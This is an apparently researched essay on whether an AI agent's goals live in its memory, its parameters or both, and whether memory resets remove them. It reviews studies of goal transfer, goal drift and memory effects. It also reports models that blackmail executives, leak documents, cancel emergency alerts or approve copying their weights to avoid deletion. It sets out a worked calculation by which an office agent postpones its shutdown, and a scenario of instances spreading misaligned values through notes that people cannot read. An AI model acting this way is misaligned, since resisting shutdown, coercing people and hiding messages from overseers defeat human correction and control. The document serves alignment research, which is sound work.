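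The study first looked for goals in the agent's internal values with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read one piece of information from a network. The probes were trained to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. They were accurate, but so were probes given only the raw game state, since a player's surroundings and inventory often reveal what to do next. The internal values therefore seemed to add no information about goals, and attempts to steer the agent with the probes' vectors failed.

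The second attempt made copies of the agent and trained each for another 50 million steps on a single new reward, while penalising large changes to the parameters. There were twelve rewards:

- killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons
- making torches or arrows
- gathering coal, iron, stone or wood
- placing stone on water or on lava

The study then took the weights that had changed most in each copy and transferred only those to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to match the retrained copy's average score over 1,000 episodes. Transferring the weights for two rewards at once mostly produced an agent that pursued both. When the study repeated the training with different random seeds, many of the same weights changed each time, whereas chance alone would have produced almost no overlap.

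These objectives were deliberately trained into an agent and moved from one network to another by copying parameters, without changing the buffer of observations. According to the study, however, the grafts may have strengthened reflexes the agent already had, such as going for coal when coal is nearby. There was no sign of a general planner that could pursue any target it was given. All twelve rewards were for things the agent already had some use for.

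Editing internal values worked in the maze because the mouse's network had to keep track of one location, and the researchers could see which values became active for it. It failed in Craftax, where they had to guess what a goal would look like. Abel and Ho propose separating the syntax of a goal representation (its form) from its semantics (its meaning), a distinction they take from linguistics and logic. Applied to Craftax, this distinction suggests that the failed probes ruled out a goal written in only one form, as a direction in the internal values. The grafts suggest that something with much the same effect was there in another form, spread over a few thousand weights.

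### Working it out again each morning

A tendency such as staying on may not need even that much, since an agent can infer from its task that it should stay on. A short calculation shows what this inference requires.

Let p be the chance that the month's invoices get paid if the office agent stays on, and q the chance if the firm switches it off. Let v be the weight the agent gives to getting them paid, and c the cost of postponing a shutdown, including any trouble it causes. An agent that weighs up these things postpones when

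(p − q) × v > c

With p = 0.95, q = 0.60, v = 100 and c = 5, the left side is 35, so the agent postpones. The reset erases yesterday's calculation, but the agent can repeat it in the morning using the standing instructions, the calendar and the model's general knowledge. Bengio and colleagues expect self-preservation to emerge this way in any sufficiently capable goal-seeking system, even one whose goal is harmless.

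A reset could make matters worse. Suppose the agent's notes record that a colleague handled the invoices well during the last outage. The agent then puts q at 0.93, which lowers the left side to 2, and it allows the shutdown. If the administrator deletes the note, q returns to 0.60 and the agent postpones the shutdown again.

The argument assumes that the agent has a goal. If it has no task and training has given it no aim of its own, then v is zero, and so is the left side, whatever p and q are. An agent can reason that staying on would help it achieve a goal, but it can't get the goal from that reasoning. What language-model agents do when nobody assigns them a goal is an empirical question. An agent may also see that staying on would be useful and still not resist, because c may be large.

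A trained habit does not depend on any of this. If training made the agent value continuing to run for its own sake, as it did with keys, the agent will postpone shutdowns even when it has no task or when q equals p. Both the trained and the inferred tendency come back after a reset, but changing the task or arranging a substitute would stop only the inferred one.

### Language models and the assistant

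Training a language model is more complicated than training an agent on a game with one clear reward. The model first learns to predict text that people wrote. Bengio and colleagues think this alone could pass on human traits, including ordinary self-preservation. An objection in line with the essay *Simulators* is that learning to predict text gives a model no preference of its own among the characters whose text it can continue, some of whom die willingly.

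After that, developers train the model to answer as one character, a helpful assistant, and a fresh session with no instructions still begins with that character. Anthropic's "soul doc" is the most direct example, since its content demonstrably reached Claude's parameters. It is weaker evidence about goals, because being able to recite a description of a character is different from being able to act on it.

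Unintended aims are harder to establish in a language model than in a maze-running agent. Researchers can test the maze agent by moving the cheese, but a language model's training covers so many situations that it is hard to say which ones are new. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* calls the usual early example, InstructGPT's willingness to help with crimes, speculative.

Bengio and colleagues, however, design around the possibility of a hidden aim. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would not pursue goals. It would keep nothing from earlier queries, so it would in effect be reset after each answer. They describe an agent's persistent internal state as the place where its goals are, which is close to the memory view, but they don't rely on the resets. They worry that a hidden agent could reconstruct its situation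 from details in the question, so they advise leaving any mention of the system itself out of the query. They also want a training objective that never rewards the system for effects on the real world. These precautions make sense only if the parameters could contain an aim that survives a reset.

### Is a disposition a goal?

A critic of the policy view can accept all the experiments but deny that they are about goals. The mouse that runs to the corner might only have a habit, like the rat that keeps running to where the water used to be, and calling that habit a goal makes the mouse sound more capable than it is. The reflexes in the Craftax study fit this description well.

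Langosco and colleagues anticipated the complaint and proposed a test, based on earlier work on telling agents from devices. Given a path, the test compares the explanation that the system is an agent heading for a particular place with the explanation that it is a device following fixed rules about what to do when it meets a wall or an empty square. They tried the test on made-up paths through a simple grid. It gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a policy that always took the shortest route to where the goal used to be, from any starting point. It gave a probability of about 7% to a policy that had memorised a single route and wandered at random when it started anywhere else.

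So there is a principled difference between a system that goes to the wrong place from any starting point and one that only repeats a fixed pattern of movement. The test is limited, though, because the researchers constructed the paths to fit the categories. They also let the devices see only the square directly ahead, which makes the device explanation easier to beat. Nobody could run the test on the office agent because, according to the researchers, the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

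A habit and a goal in the parameters both survive the reset, so the distinction matters less to the administrator than it might seem. It matters more for how much damage the agent can do. If the office agent clicks "postpone" on shutdown notices out of habit, moving the button may be enough to stop it, but if it is aiming to stay on, it will look for another way to avoid being shut down.

### What the administrator would see

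On the policy view, a memory reset leaves trained goals in place, though the administrator might not notice this at first. The erased notes also held practical knowledge, such as how to renew the server lease and whom to ask about the calendar. Without them, the agent pursues the same aim less competently, and there may be fewer postponed shutdowns for a few days, which the administrator could easily take as evidence that the aim was in the notes. If the behaviour returns as the agent relearns how the office works, and the new notes contain nothing about staying on, the parameters become the more likely source, though planning from the task would produce the same behaviour.

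Removing a trained aim requires changing the parameters. Rolling back to a version from before the aim appeared works, but it may discard much useful training. The alternative is further training in situations where the proxy and the intended goal require different actions. For CoinRun, that meant levels with the coin in an unexpected place. For the office agent, it would mean practice tasks in which the agent shuts down on schedule, somebody else pays the invoices, and the run still earns full reward.

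## The view that goals arise from memory and policy together

On the joint view, a goal need not have a single location. A designer can move a goal from an agent's memory into its parameters, or the reverse, without changing what the agent does. A memory reset would remove the goal only from the version that stores it in memory, even though both had behaved identically before it.

### Moving a goal between stores

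Some policies take their goal as an input. Researchers call them goal-conditioned and write them as

π(a | o, g)

where g is the goal, such as a pair of coordinates or a written instruction. If g always has the same value, g*, one can define a policy that has no goal input at all:

π*(a | o) = π(a | o, g*)

The two policies give every action the same probability after every observation, so they behave identically. Conversely, a designer can combine separate policies for several goals into one policy and use g to select among them.

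Suppose an agent in a T-shaped maze goes up a corridor to a junction and turns left or right. It can tell only whether it is in the corridor or at the junction, and its memory is a single bit. The designer sets the bit to 1 before the first run, and a memory reset returns it to 0. The policy is a table of actions, and the table's entries serve as the parameters.

One agent, the reading agent, gets its destination from memory:

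| Observation | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Forward | Forward |
| Junction | Left | Right |

Another, the fixed agent, has its destination built in:

| Observation | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Forward | Forward |
| Junction | Right | Right |

While the bit is 1, both agents turn right on every run. Now suppose that the designer also kept an older table for each agent, one that always turned left. The resets have these effects:

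| Operation | Reading agent | Fixed agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Turns right | Turns right |
| Memory reset | Turns left | Turns right |
| Rollback to the older table | Turns left | Turns left |

The reading agent's goal depends on both its memory and its policy. Changing the bit in memory sends the agent to the other arm, and so does swapping the two junction entries in its policy table. The 1 means "right" only because those entries map it to a right turn.

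Resets become much less useful if the reading agent's corridor entries also make it set the bit to 1 as it goes forward. This note-taking agent still reads its destination from memory at the junction, so it turns left if an administrator clears the bit at that moment. But if the administrator clears the bit between runs, as in a nightly reset, the agent sets it again on the way up the corridor and turns right as before.

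### Policies that write their own memory

Researchers have trained note-taking agents like this since the 1990s. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave a learning agent a few bits of memory outside its policy. The agent saw the bits along with its other observations and had extra actions for setting and clearing them.

In one of their tasks, a cart has to carry a load from one end of a track to the other, but it can't see whether it is loaded. One bit of memory is enough. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while the bit is set. At the loading point it clears the bit and drives left. In most training runs, the cart learned to make the trip in the fewest possible steps.

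Suppose somebody clears the cart's bit while it is still on its way out. The cart's rule then makes it turn round and drive back empty. When it reaches the unloading point, it sets the bit and goes out for the load again, so the reset wastes only one journey. The cart's bit records how far the job has got, whereas the reading agent's bit determines where the agent ends up. Both have one bit of memory, and only their policies make the cart's bit a belief and the reading agent's bit a goal.

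Peshkin and colleagues also note that with enough bits of external memory, the best policy without internal memory makes the whole agent behave optimally. *The act of remembering* (2020) repeats the point, but adds that standard training methods gave poor results in earlier work with binary memories. Its agents learned well once the memory had a more suitable structure. Two arrangements can therefore be equivalent in theory even though one is much easier to learn through training.

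The policy also learns what to store in memory. In one maze in *Learning What to Memorize* (2021), the successful agent learned to store its observations of corners and T-junctions, which were rare and therefore the most informative about its location. Erasing those records would not reduce the agent's tendency to make them again.

### Training a prompt into the parameters

Developers can do with a language model roughly what the fixed agent's designer did with a table. They run the model on many tasks with a prompt, record its outputs, remove the prompt, and train the model to produce the same outputs without it. If θ is the original set of parameters and θ′ the new one, the aim is

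π(a | o, no prompt; θ′) ≈ π(a | o, prompt; θ)

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Seth Herd cites *Memento No More*, a method for getting agents to internalize hints, as an example of memory that stores skills in weights instead of text. Once an agent has internalized a hint, deleting the hint has no effect.

This equation holds only approximately, unlike the one for π*, because the training covers a limited set of tasks and the two models may differ on any others. If the prompt contained a goal, the retrained model might pursue it only on tasks like those in training, or it might have learned a proxy for the goal, as the keys agent did.

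### A transplanted memory and an erased network

Experiments on small agents have changed either the memory or the policy while keeping the other. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained blind agents to reach targets in simulated copies of real houses. At each step, an agent received its target's coordinates and its own position and heading, but it could find walls only by bumping into them. Its memory was a hidden state that started empty in every episode. In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached their targets 95.1% of the time, but agents without memory almost never did.

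After an agent reached its target, the researchers copied its final memory into a second agent, called a probe, which had the same design but separately trained parameters. They placed the probe at the original starting point and gave it the same target. The probe took much shorter routes, scoring 85.0% on a measure of path efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

Part of that gap arose because the probe never had to attempt the episodes that the first agent had failed. A fairer comparison is with probes that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had guided along the same path. Probes given the trained agent's memory did 13 points better than either.

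The transplanted memory carried knowledge of the house, while the probe's navigation skill came from its own parameters. Its goal came from neither, since the target coordinates arrived with each observation. The memory was equally useful when the probe had to go from the target back to the start, which suggests that the memory didn't contain the destination. The researchers had also trained the probe to use the transplanted memory, so the experiment wasn't a simple memory swap.

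Wijmans and colleagues then trained agents in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same from one episode to the next. These agents learned the shortest routes through that house and always reached their targets there, but they never reached them in a new house. Each episode still began with an empty memory, so their knowledge of the layout must have been in the parameters. Depending on how an agent was trained, it can hold such knowledge permanently or have to collect it again in every episode.

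In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) erased parameters but kept the record of experience. Many reinforcement learning algorithms store this record, made up of past steps and their rewards, in a replay buffer and train the network on it repeatedly. The researchers found that a network could learn too much from its earliest steps. In an extreme case, they updated an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 steps, and it failed to recover even after almost a million more steps.

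As a remedy, they periodically replaced some or all of the network's parameters with random values but left the buffer alone. On simulated robot tasks, they replaced one algorithm's entire network every 200,000 steps. Performance dropped each time but soon recovered, within a few thousand steps on one task, and on several tasks it then rose above its earlier level. A new network could even learn quickly from a failing agent's buffer. But periodically emptying the buffer badly hurt performance.

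In this study, the skill was in the parameters and disappeared with them. The buffer survived, and the algorithm used its record of how the world responds to rebuild the skill. The buffer also contained the rewards, so it could help direct a new network towards the same outcome. The study doesn't test whether a mistaken goal would come back too. If an agent had learned to pursue keys instead of chests, a new network trained on its buffer might learn to pursue chests.

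A replay buffer also differs from an agent's notes because only the training algorithm uses it, and the policy does not use it to choose actions. The result matters more for rollbacks than for memory resets. If the office agent's supplier restored an older model and then trained it on saved logs in which the agent earned more reward when it stayed on, the preference for staying on could form again.

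### New beliefs and fixed values

None of these experiments changed an agent's goal by changing its memory. Herd argues that this could happen in a language agent even if its trained values never change. Suppose training has made an agent helpful, harmless and honest towards people. While working, it concludes that some animals or AI systems are people too, and it saves that conclusion to memory. The same values now lead it to be helpful, harmless and honest towards them as well. Herd compares this to a child who finds out where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian.

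Changing the office agent's belief about its lease date affected only one renewal, but changing its belief about who counts as a person could redirect its behaviour in many situations. If a goal is whatever can redirect behaviour that broadly, the second belief is part of the agent's goal, even though it is worded as a statement of fact. Wiping the memory would restore the agent's earlier behaviour without changing any of its trained values.

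An agent almost certainly needs beliefs to apply values stated in general terms. It is much less clear how often agents will form beliefs with such large effects, and Herd had little evidence about this. He mentioned ChatGPT conversations in which a character known as Nova claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and the product's memory feature may have contributed to these claims. He also mentioned long conversations between language models that ended in radical statements. But he had not read deeply into these reports or reproduced them, and he called for proper experiments.

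Juggins (2026), in *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, ran an experiment close to Herd's example. Juggins invented a 2027 report in which a research consortium concludes that certain advanced language models are moral persons. Juggins trained one copy of Qwen3-32B on 6,903 synthetic documents about the report, and left another copy's parameters unchanged but put a summary of the report in its prompt. Both copies tended to accept the report as true.

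Juggins then asked 50 questions about an AI that had taken money from its user's bitcoin wallet, claiming it as payment for degrading work. Without knowledge of the report, the model almost never sympathized with the AI. The retrained copy sympathized in 38% of its answers, and the prompted copy did so considerably more often.

Next, an automated auditor held longer conversations with the retrained copy in seven scenarios. In the scenario about AI welfare, the model called itself a moral person, although the invented report was about other models. In one conversation it also approved of secretly copying its own weights to another server to avoid deletion, but insisted that disabling a shutdown mechanism would be wrong.

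The retraining made little difference in five of the other scenarios, including one that tested whether the model would comply with a shutdown and one that gave it the chance to blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. In the remaining scenario, the model made up tool calls, which spoiled the comparison.

The experiment supports a limited version of Herd's claim. A new belief can change how a model applies its values, but in these tests it did so mainly when the conversation was about that belief. The experiment included only about five conversations per scenario. Juggins also gave the model the belief, so the results don't show that an agent would reach it unaided. The same content had more effect in the prompt than in the weights, so text and parameters are not exactly interchangeable. Juggins suspects that the retrained copy needed a cue, such as the year 2027, to recall what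 it had learned.

### How goals could change during deployment

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a six-post sequence, considers agents that keep learning while in use. It rates current models as very weak continual learners compared with a person learning a job, so most of its claims about goals are forecasts. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, lists three ways an agent's goals could change.

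One is training on work that nobody has checked. Before release, developers can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour. After release, an agent that keeps learning trains on whatever its users give it, and becomes more like an agent that does well at that work. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. Developers do want agents to learn from their work. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), for instance, proposes continual learning as a service for deployed agents.

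The evidence for this route is indirect. The keys agent showed that training can produce a goal nobody intended, and a deployed agent's training would be harder to supervise. The post's closest example from a language model is a system that learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding signs that an AI had written it. The task gave the system bad incentives, but no change in its goals was measured.

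Another route is reflection, in which an agent may notice that its values conflict or don't cover a new situation, and look for a simpler principle that explains them. The post calls this value systematization, a term from the researcher Richard Ngo, whose main example is a person who starts from ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian. The new principle may agree with the old values in familiar cases but depart badly from them elsewhere.

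One objection is that an agent can pursue its highest goals without questioning them. The post's answer is that planning involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, and that an agent may extend this habit to higher goals. Developers may also encourage such questioning. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, and says the company hopes Claude will endorse those values after careful reflection. This answer shows that an agent would be able to question its main goals, but not that it would do so, and the post acknowledges that several other researchers disagree.

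If an agent resolves a conflict between two of its trained values and saves its conclusion to memory, a reset would erase the conclusion but not the conflict. The agent can face the same conflict again in its next session and may resolve it the same way.

In the remaining route, goals spread between separate running copies of an agent. Several copies may share one memory bank, as some coding agents already share a file of instructions, so a note written by one can affect them all. The post describes a primitive case in which some chatbot characters persuaded users to post prompts online that would bring up the same character in other chats. The routes could also combine if an agent picked up a bad aim from its work, turned it into a general principle and passed it on.

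### Which values get passed on

Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), argues that some values are much more likely to spread than others. An instance that wants lasting influence over the world has a reason to make later instances want the same thing, because they can carry on the work, whereas an instance that merely likes short file names has no such reason. Mallen adds that many influence-seeking values are dangerous.

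He imagines an AI that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but now and then it leaves a prominent note for later instances in a memory bank that people can't read. The notes make the concern more common and more important among the instances that read them, until those instances are willing to sabotage the training of future models. Tests before release could miss this, because the AI rarely had the aim at that point.

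The argument resembles one about epidemics. Let R be the average number of later instances that take up a value from each instance that has it. If R is 2, a value that starts in one instance will reach 1,024 in the tenth round of copying. If R is 0.5, it will almost certainly have died out by then. In these terms, Mallen claims that an agent with an influence-seeking value will try to raise R.

Trying may not be enough, because R also depends on whether later instances accept what they read, which comes largely from their parameters. In Juggins's experiment, even a belief that the model had learned from thousands of documents affected few of its decisions. R depends on supervision too, since people may notice the notes and delete them. A value can also spread without any agent wanting it to. If a note about filing reports also recommends cutting corners, instances may keep reading it because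 the filing advice is useful.

The third post in the 2026 sequence cites cases in which language models, playing characters that valued their own survival or replication, tried to influence the training data of other models. This fits Mallen's argument, but people are most likely to notice and report characters that try to get themselves copied, so such cases are weak evidence of how other values spread. Mallen called the risk "currently speculative" and knew of no clear concrete examples.

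### What a reset can undo

On the joint view, resetting an agent's memory can undo what it acquired during deployment but not what it learned in training. Mallen's countermeasures, which include periodically deleting the long-term memory, rely on this. If an AI wasn't badly misaligned when its deployment began, its developer can almost always return it to that state.

How hard the return is depends on where the agent stored what it acquired:

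| Where the change is | What undoes it | What else is lost | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in explicit memory | Deleting the entry or the whole memory | Little, or everything in the notes | Similar work with the same parameters |
| Parameters updated during deployment | Rolling back to the released version | Everything the weights learned since release | Retraining on the same records |
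| Parameters set before deployment | Further training, or a still older version | Possibly much of the model's ability | Training with the same flaw |

Text is easier to undo than a change to the weights because an administrator can often find the entry that caused the trouble and delete only that entry. A change to the weights has no separate entry to delete. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* reports that learning a new fact can lead a model to apply it wrongly in unrelated contexts. Juggins found almost the opposite problem, in which the model often failed to apply a fact where it was relevant. In both cases, someone who knows what the agent learned may not know which behaviour to check.

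Weight updates also make earlier safety tests less informative. In the 2026 talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan points out that many alignment techniques assume a single, unchanging base model. A developer who rolls back the weights at least returns to a model that has been through the earlier tests.

Storing goals as text has its own risks. An agent can copy a file much more easily than its weights, so a goal stored as text may reach other agents before anyone deletes the original. A memory entry can also look harmless to people while influencing the model that reads it. Juggins's results suggest that text can affect a model more strongly than training does while the text is in context.

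The administrator could also test the joint view. Suppose the firm resets the office agent monthly instead of nightly. After each reset, the agent allows shutdowns for two weeks and then starts postponing them. By then, its notes again describe outages as the main threat to the invoices. The administrator could delete that remark and leave everything else, including what the agent has learned about calendars and server leases. If the postponements stop, the remark was helping to keep the agent resisting shutdown. If the agent writes a similar remark the following week, deleting it again will help for only another week, and the firm will need to change the parameters or the work that keeps prompting such remarks.

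## Does an agent with its memory cleared still pursue the goal?

After a reset, an agent may start work with no goal in its text, or with a new instruction that conflicts with what its training favoured. The three views predict different behaviour in each case.

If goals are in the text, an agent without a stored goal should have no lasting aim. It may still act, since the remaining text can lead the model to play a character with its own aims, but those aims should change whenever the text does. It should also follow instructions to act against its training. If goals are in the parameters, a trained aim should appear even when no goal is written down, and an agent instructed to act against that aim should gradually return to it. If goals depend on both, an aim appears only when the text activates a tendency in the parameters, so the same text could redirect one model and have no effect on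 another.

A language model needs some input before it can respond, so no test can start it from an empty text. Experimenters instead delete the text that states the goal and keep the text that describes the rest of the situation.

### Deleting the stated goal

The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues. A model learns from company emails that the company is about to replace or restrict it. Depending on the scenario, it can blackmail an executive, leak confidential documents to an outsider, or cancel an emergency alert. Cancelling the alert is classed as murder. The goal in the instructions and the threat in the emails are separate settings, so an experimenter can remove the goal and keep the threat.

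The models from that study are now old, but Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMI*, reran the test on six models with public weights. They ran each of the three scenarios under four conditions, 25 times per combination. They mainly wanted to change how much a model trusts other people, but they also report results for the models as released. The table gives the rates of harmful action for Qwen3.5-27B, released in February 2026. "Latent" is the test's own label.

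| Goal and threat | Blackmail | Leak | Cancelled alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit goal, replacement | 76% | 96% | 56% |
| Explicit goal, restriction | 76% | 96% | 64% |
| Latent goal, replacement | 76% | 68% | 12% |
| No goal, replacement | 64% | 4% | 0% |

Deleting the goal almost eliminated document leaks and alert cancellations, as the memory view predicts. It made no clear difference to blackmail, because the gap between 76% (19 of 25 runs) and 64% (16 of 25) could easily be due to chance. A reset that removed only the goal would have prevented nearly all of this model's document leaks, but it would not have stopped the model from blackmailing an executive.

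None of the other five models blackmailed anyone in more than 8% of runs under any condition. They received the same text as Qwen3.5-27B, so the difference must come from their parameters. The parameters also affected how much the wording of the goal mattered. Llama-3.1-70B leaked documents in 80% of runs with the explicit goal, 12% with the latent one and none without a goal. Llama-3.1-8B still cancelled the alert in 24% of runs without a goal. Averaged over the six models, deleting the goal under a threat of replacement cut leaking from 55% to 5% of runs and cancelled alerts from 27% to 7%, but blackmail only from 13% to 11%.

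These figures have limited generality. Each condition is a single prompt that the researchers sampled repeatedly, so a quirk in its wording could affect all 25 runs. They also turned off the Qwen models' step-by-step reasoning.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on a smaller scale, and found no harmful actions in any of its 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompting method. But some of the blackmail replies hit a length limit before the model stated a decision, and the reasoning models had only three runs each. A model that blackmails 30% of the time would have about a one-in-three chance of not doing so in any of three runs (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

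### Whether the situation supplies a goal

Blackmail without a stated goal is weaker evidence for the policy view than it seems, because a model that has lost its goal sentence still has the emails. They contain a threat to its operation and a compromising fact it could use to stop that threat. In a thriller, these details would lead to blackmail, and a network trained to continue text might continue them the same way. In the terms of the essay *Simulators*, the emails could lead the model to simulate a character who fights to survive, and it would stop doing so if the emails were removed.

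*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) argues that the threat itself is the motive. It claims that a model ordinarily complies to manage threats, and switches to control when compliance can't prevent a shutdown. Its evidence includes Lynch and colleagues' report that models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement had identical goals.

That resembles the devaluation test for the office agent, because a model whose successor has the same goals has little reason to stay on for the sake of those goals. One possibility is that the models were responding to a threat instead, but the threat account fits less well with another of the paper's examples, a 2025 study by Gomez in which two models acted coercively with neither a goal conflict nor an imminent threat.

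The paper also reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed significantly more often when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real. A belief formed during the session may therefore change how often a model blackmails, even when its goal and parameters stay the same. For the same reason, a blackmail rate of zero in a newer model may only mean that the model recognised a famous test.

In the leaking scenario, the text contains both a threat and an outsider's request for the documents. Lasnier and colleagues altered the models' internal values to make them more trusting. With no goal in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B went from never leaking to leaking in every run at the strongest setting, although its instructions and parameters had not changed. The outsider's request could evidently take the place of a goal if the model was disposed to act on it. Making the models more trusting did not generally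 increase blackmail or cancelled alerts, which nobody in those scenarios asks for.

An unfinished task can also supply a goal. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes recent tests in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. It also cites a questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues (2023), in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. This suggests that training can affect the preference, though choosing an answer is very different from disabling a shutdown mechanism. In the paper's own test, a small model chooses between "keep" and "stop", and the paper does not treat "keep" as proof that the model aims to preserve itself.

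Measuring how much the threat contributes would require runs with neither a goal nor a threat, but all twelve of Lasnier and colleagues' variants include a threat.

The island experiment comes closer. Cloos and colleagues opened each session with the word "Begin" and prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped, but gave it no task. The agents still climbed hills, went bowling with a rock, and set themselves challenges such as reaching a height of 30 units, which had no significance on the island. Sometimes they rested, answering each prompt with a single dot.

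However, the agents' files included a SOUL.md that described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. This description didn't assign a task, but it did encourage the agent to spend its time exploring. The researchers also ran five agents without this file and with a shorter system prompt. That comparison is needed to tell how much of the activity came from the description.

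The model's parameters also affected how the agents behaved. Three Claude models received the same starting files, and a language model that wasn't told which model had produced each transcript rated them for four signs of play. Over ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5 on each sign. Copies of the same model also behaved differently from one another. One Opus agent drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, each time checking a list of what it had already made and choosing something new.

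So an agent may still act without an assigned goal. Its actions could come from a trained aim, the situation it is in, or both, and these experiments can't fully separate the two.

### When instructions oppose training

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from the goal in its instructions as it works. If an agent keeps its trained aims regardless of its instructions, it should drift towards those aims more readily than away from them.

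The first goal-drift study found movement in both directions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and a stream of emails and news articles argued for the other goal. The drift score compared the share of the budget that went into the right stocks with and without this pressure:

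drift = share without pressure − share with pressure

A model that put 80% of its budget into the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure would get a drift score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 from the profit goal and by 0.25 to 0.37 from the emissions goal. The larger drift from profit might reflect a trained preference for the environment, but the researchers point out that the messages in the profit tests may have differed in some subtle way. Telling the models that the stated goal was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

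The study also tested models that had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to their main one. The longer a model had spent on the temporary goal, the worse it was at switching back. Filling the same stretch of context with one repeated token caused much less drift, so distance from the instructions didn't seem to be the reason. Filling the context with examples of the model giving meaningless replies did cause drift. The researchers took this as suggestive evidence that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour.

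Those models date from 2024, and newer ones drift much less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-trading test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the models except GPT-4o mini, kept for comparison, showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

The researchers then gave the newer models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue from there. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse, although their own parameters had kept them on course before they were given the transcript. Some reasoning models seemed to identify the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the study's experiments.

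Another of their experiments is even closer to a partial reset. A model traded for profit for 15 steps. Then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make emissions the goal, but left the transcript in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, though the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. So an administrator who edits the goal but leaves the session open may see some models continue the old behaviour. This doesn't show that the old goal was in the parameters, because the transcript was full of examples of the old behaviour, which clearing the context would remove.

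In the trading tests, it is hard to say which goal the models' training favoured. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) used conflicts where this is easier to guess, such as convenience against security, and tested each one in both directions. For example, one set of instructions had the agent skip a security check to save time, and another required it to perform the check. Each agent worked through twelve requests, with or without comments in the code that argued against its instructions. If the comments alone caused the drift, it should have been about equal in both directions.

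When GPT-5 mini's instructions favoured speed and the comments argued for security, it was breaking the instructions in every run by the ninth request. When the roles were reversed, it drifted little. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both drifted towards anonymising user data after being told not to, and towards keeping passwords out of the code after being told to put them in. By contrast, Grok Code Fast 1's only clearly deliberate drift in the tests on user data was away from privacy, when it exported complete user records for a machine-learning model.

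Most of this drift depended on comments in the code that opposed the agent's instructions. Without such comments, Haiku 4.5 rarely broke its instructions. On the task about user data, GPT-5 mini went from no violations without comments to almost complete violation with them. The agents' trained values seem to have determined which arguments could sway them, and the comments supplied those arguments. The joint view predicts this result, which is hard to explain on either of the other views. If the text decided everything, reversing the roles should not have mattered so much. If training decided everything, the agents should have broken their instructions even without the comments.

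The test was limited to small codebases, artificially binary choices, and conflicts involving a value related to safety. The researchers inferred the agents' trained values from their behaviour, without a record of what the developers had trained them to do. GPT-5 mini broke the convenience instructions increasingly often even without comments, but a separate check found no deliberate violations in that case, so these may have been mistakes.

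Drift tended to grow over a session, which is a reason to clear the context before each request. But the comments are in the code, so the agent would read them again the next time it opened the file.

### Changing only the memory

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Dabas, Jeong and colleagues changed only the stored notes about the user and kept the model, task and tools the same. Each of their 105 scenarios is a professional task in which the agent has to choose settings for a tool. In one, the agent merges a large product catalogue and can make the validation step quick or comprehensive. The notes describe private habits irrelevant to the task, such as skimming novels.

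The researchers ran every scenario with biased notes like these, with neutral notes of similar length and detail, and with no notes at all. They then measured how many of the important settings had changed for the worse compared with the runs without notes:

degradation rate = important settings that got worse ÷ all important settings

Across eight models, the rates were 0.38 to 0.83 with the biased notes and 0.05 to 0.12 with the neutral notes. The effect persisted when three widely used memory systems handled storage and retrieval. Those systems often kept the preference in a remark but dropped its personal setting, which turned a habit from the user's private life into a general directive.

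These are worst cases, not estimates of how often the problem occurs in an ordinary office. An automated process revised each scenario over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 choose worse settings, and the researchers kept the most effective version. Some of the effect also came from shared vocabulary, as when a note mentioned "economy" travel and the tool had an "economy" setting. To control for this, the researchers paired each set of notes with a different scenario that targeted the same bias but shared none of their key terms. After this change, 85% of the extra degradation remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

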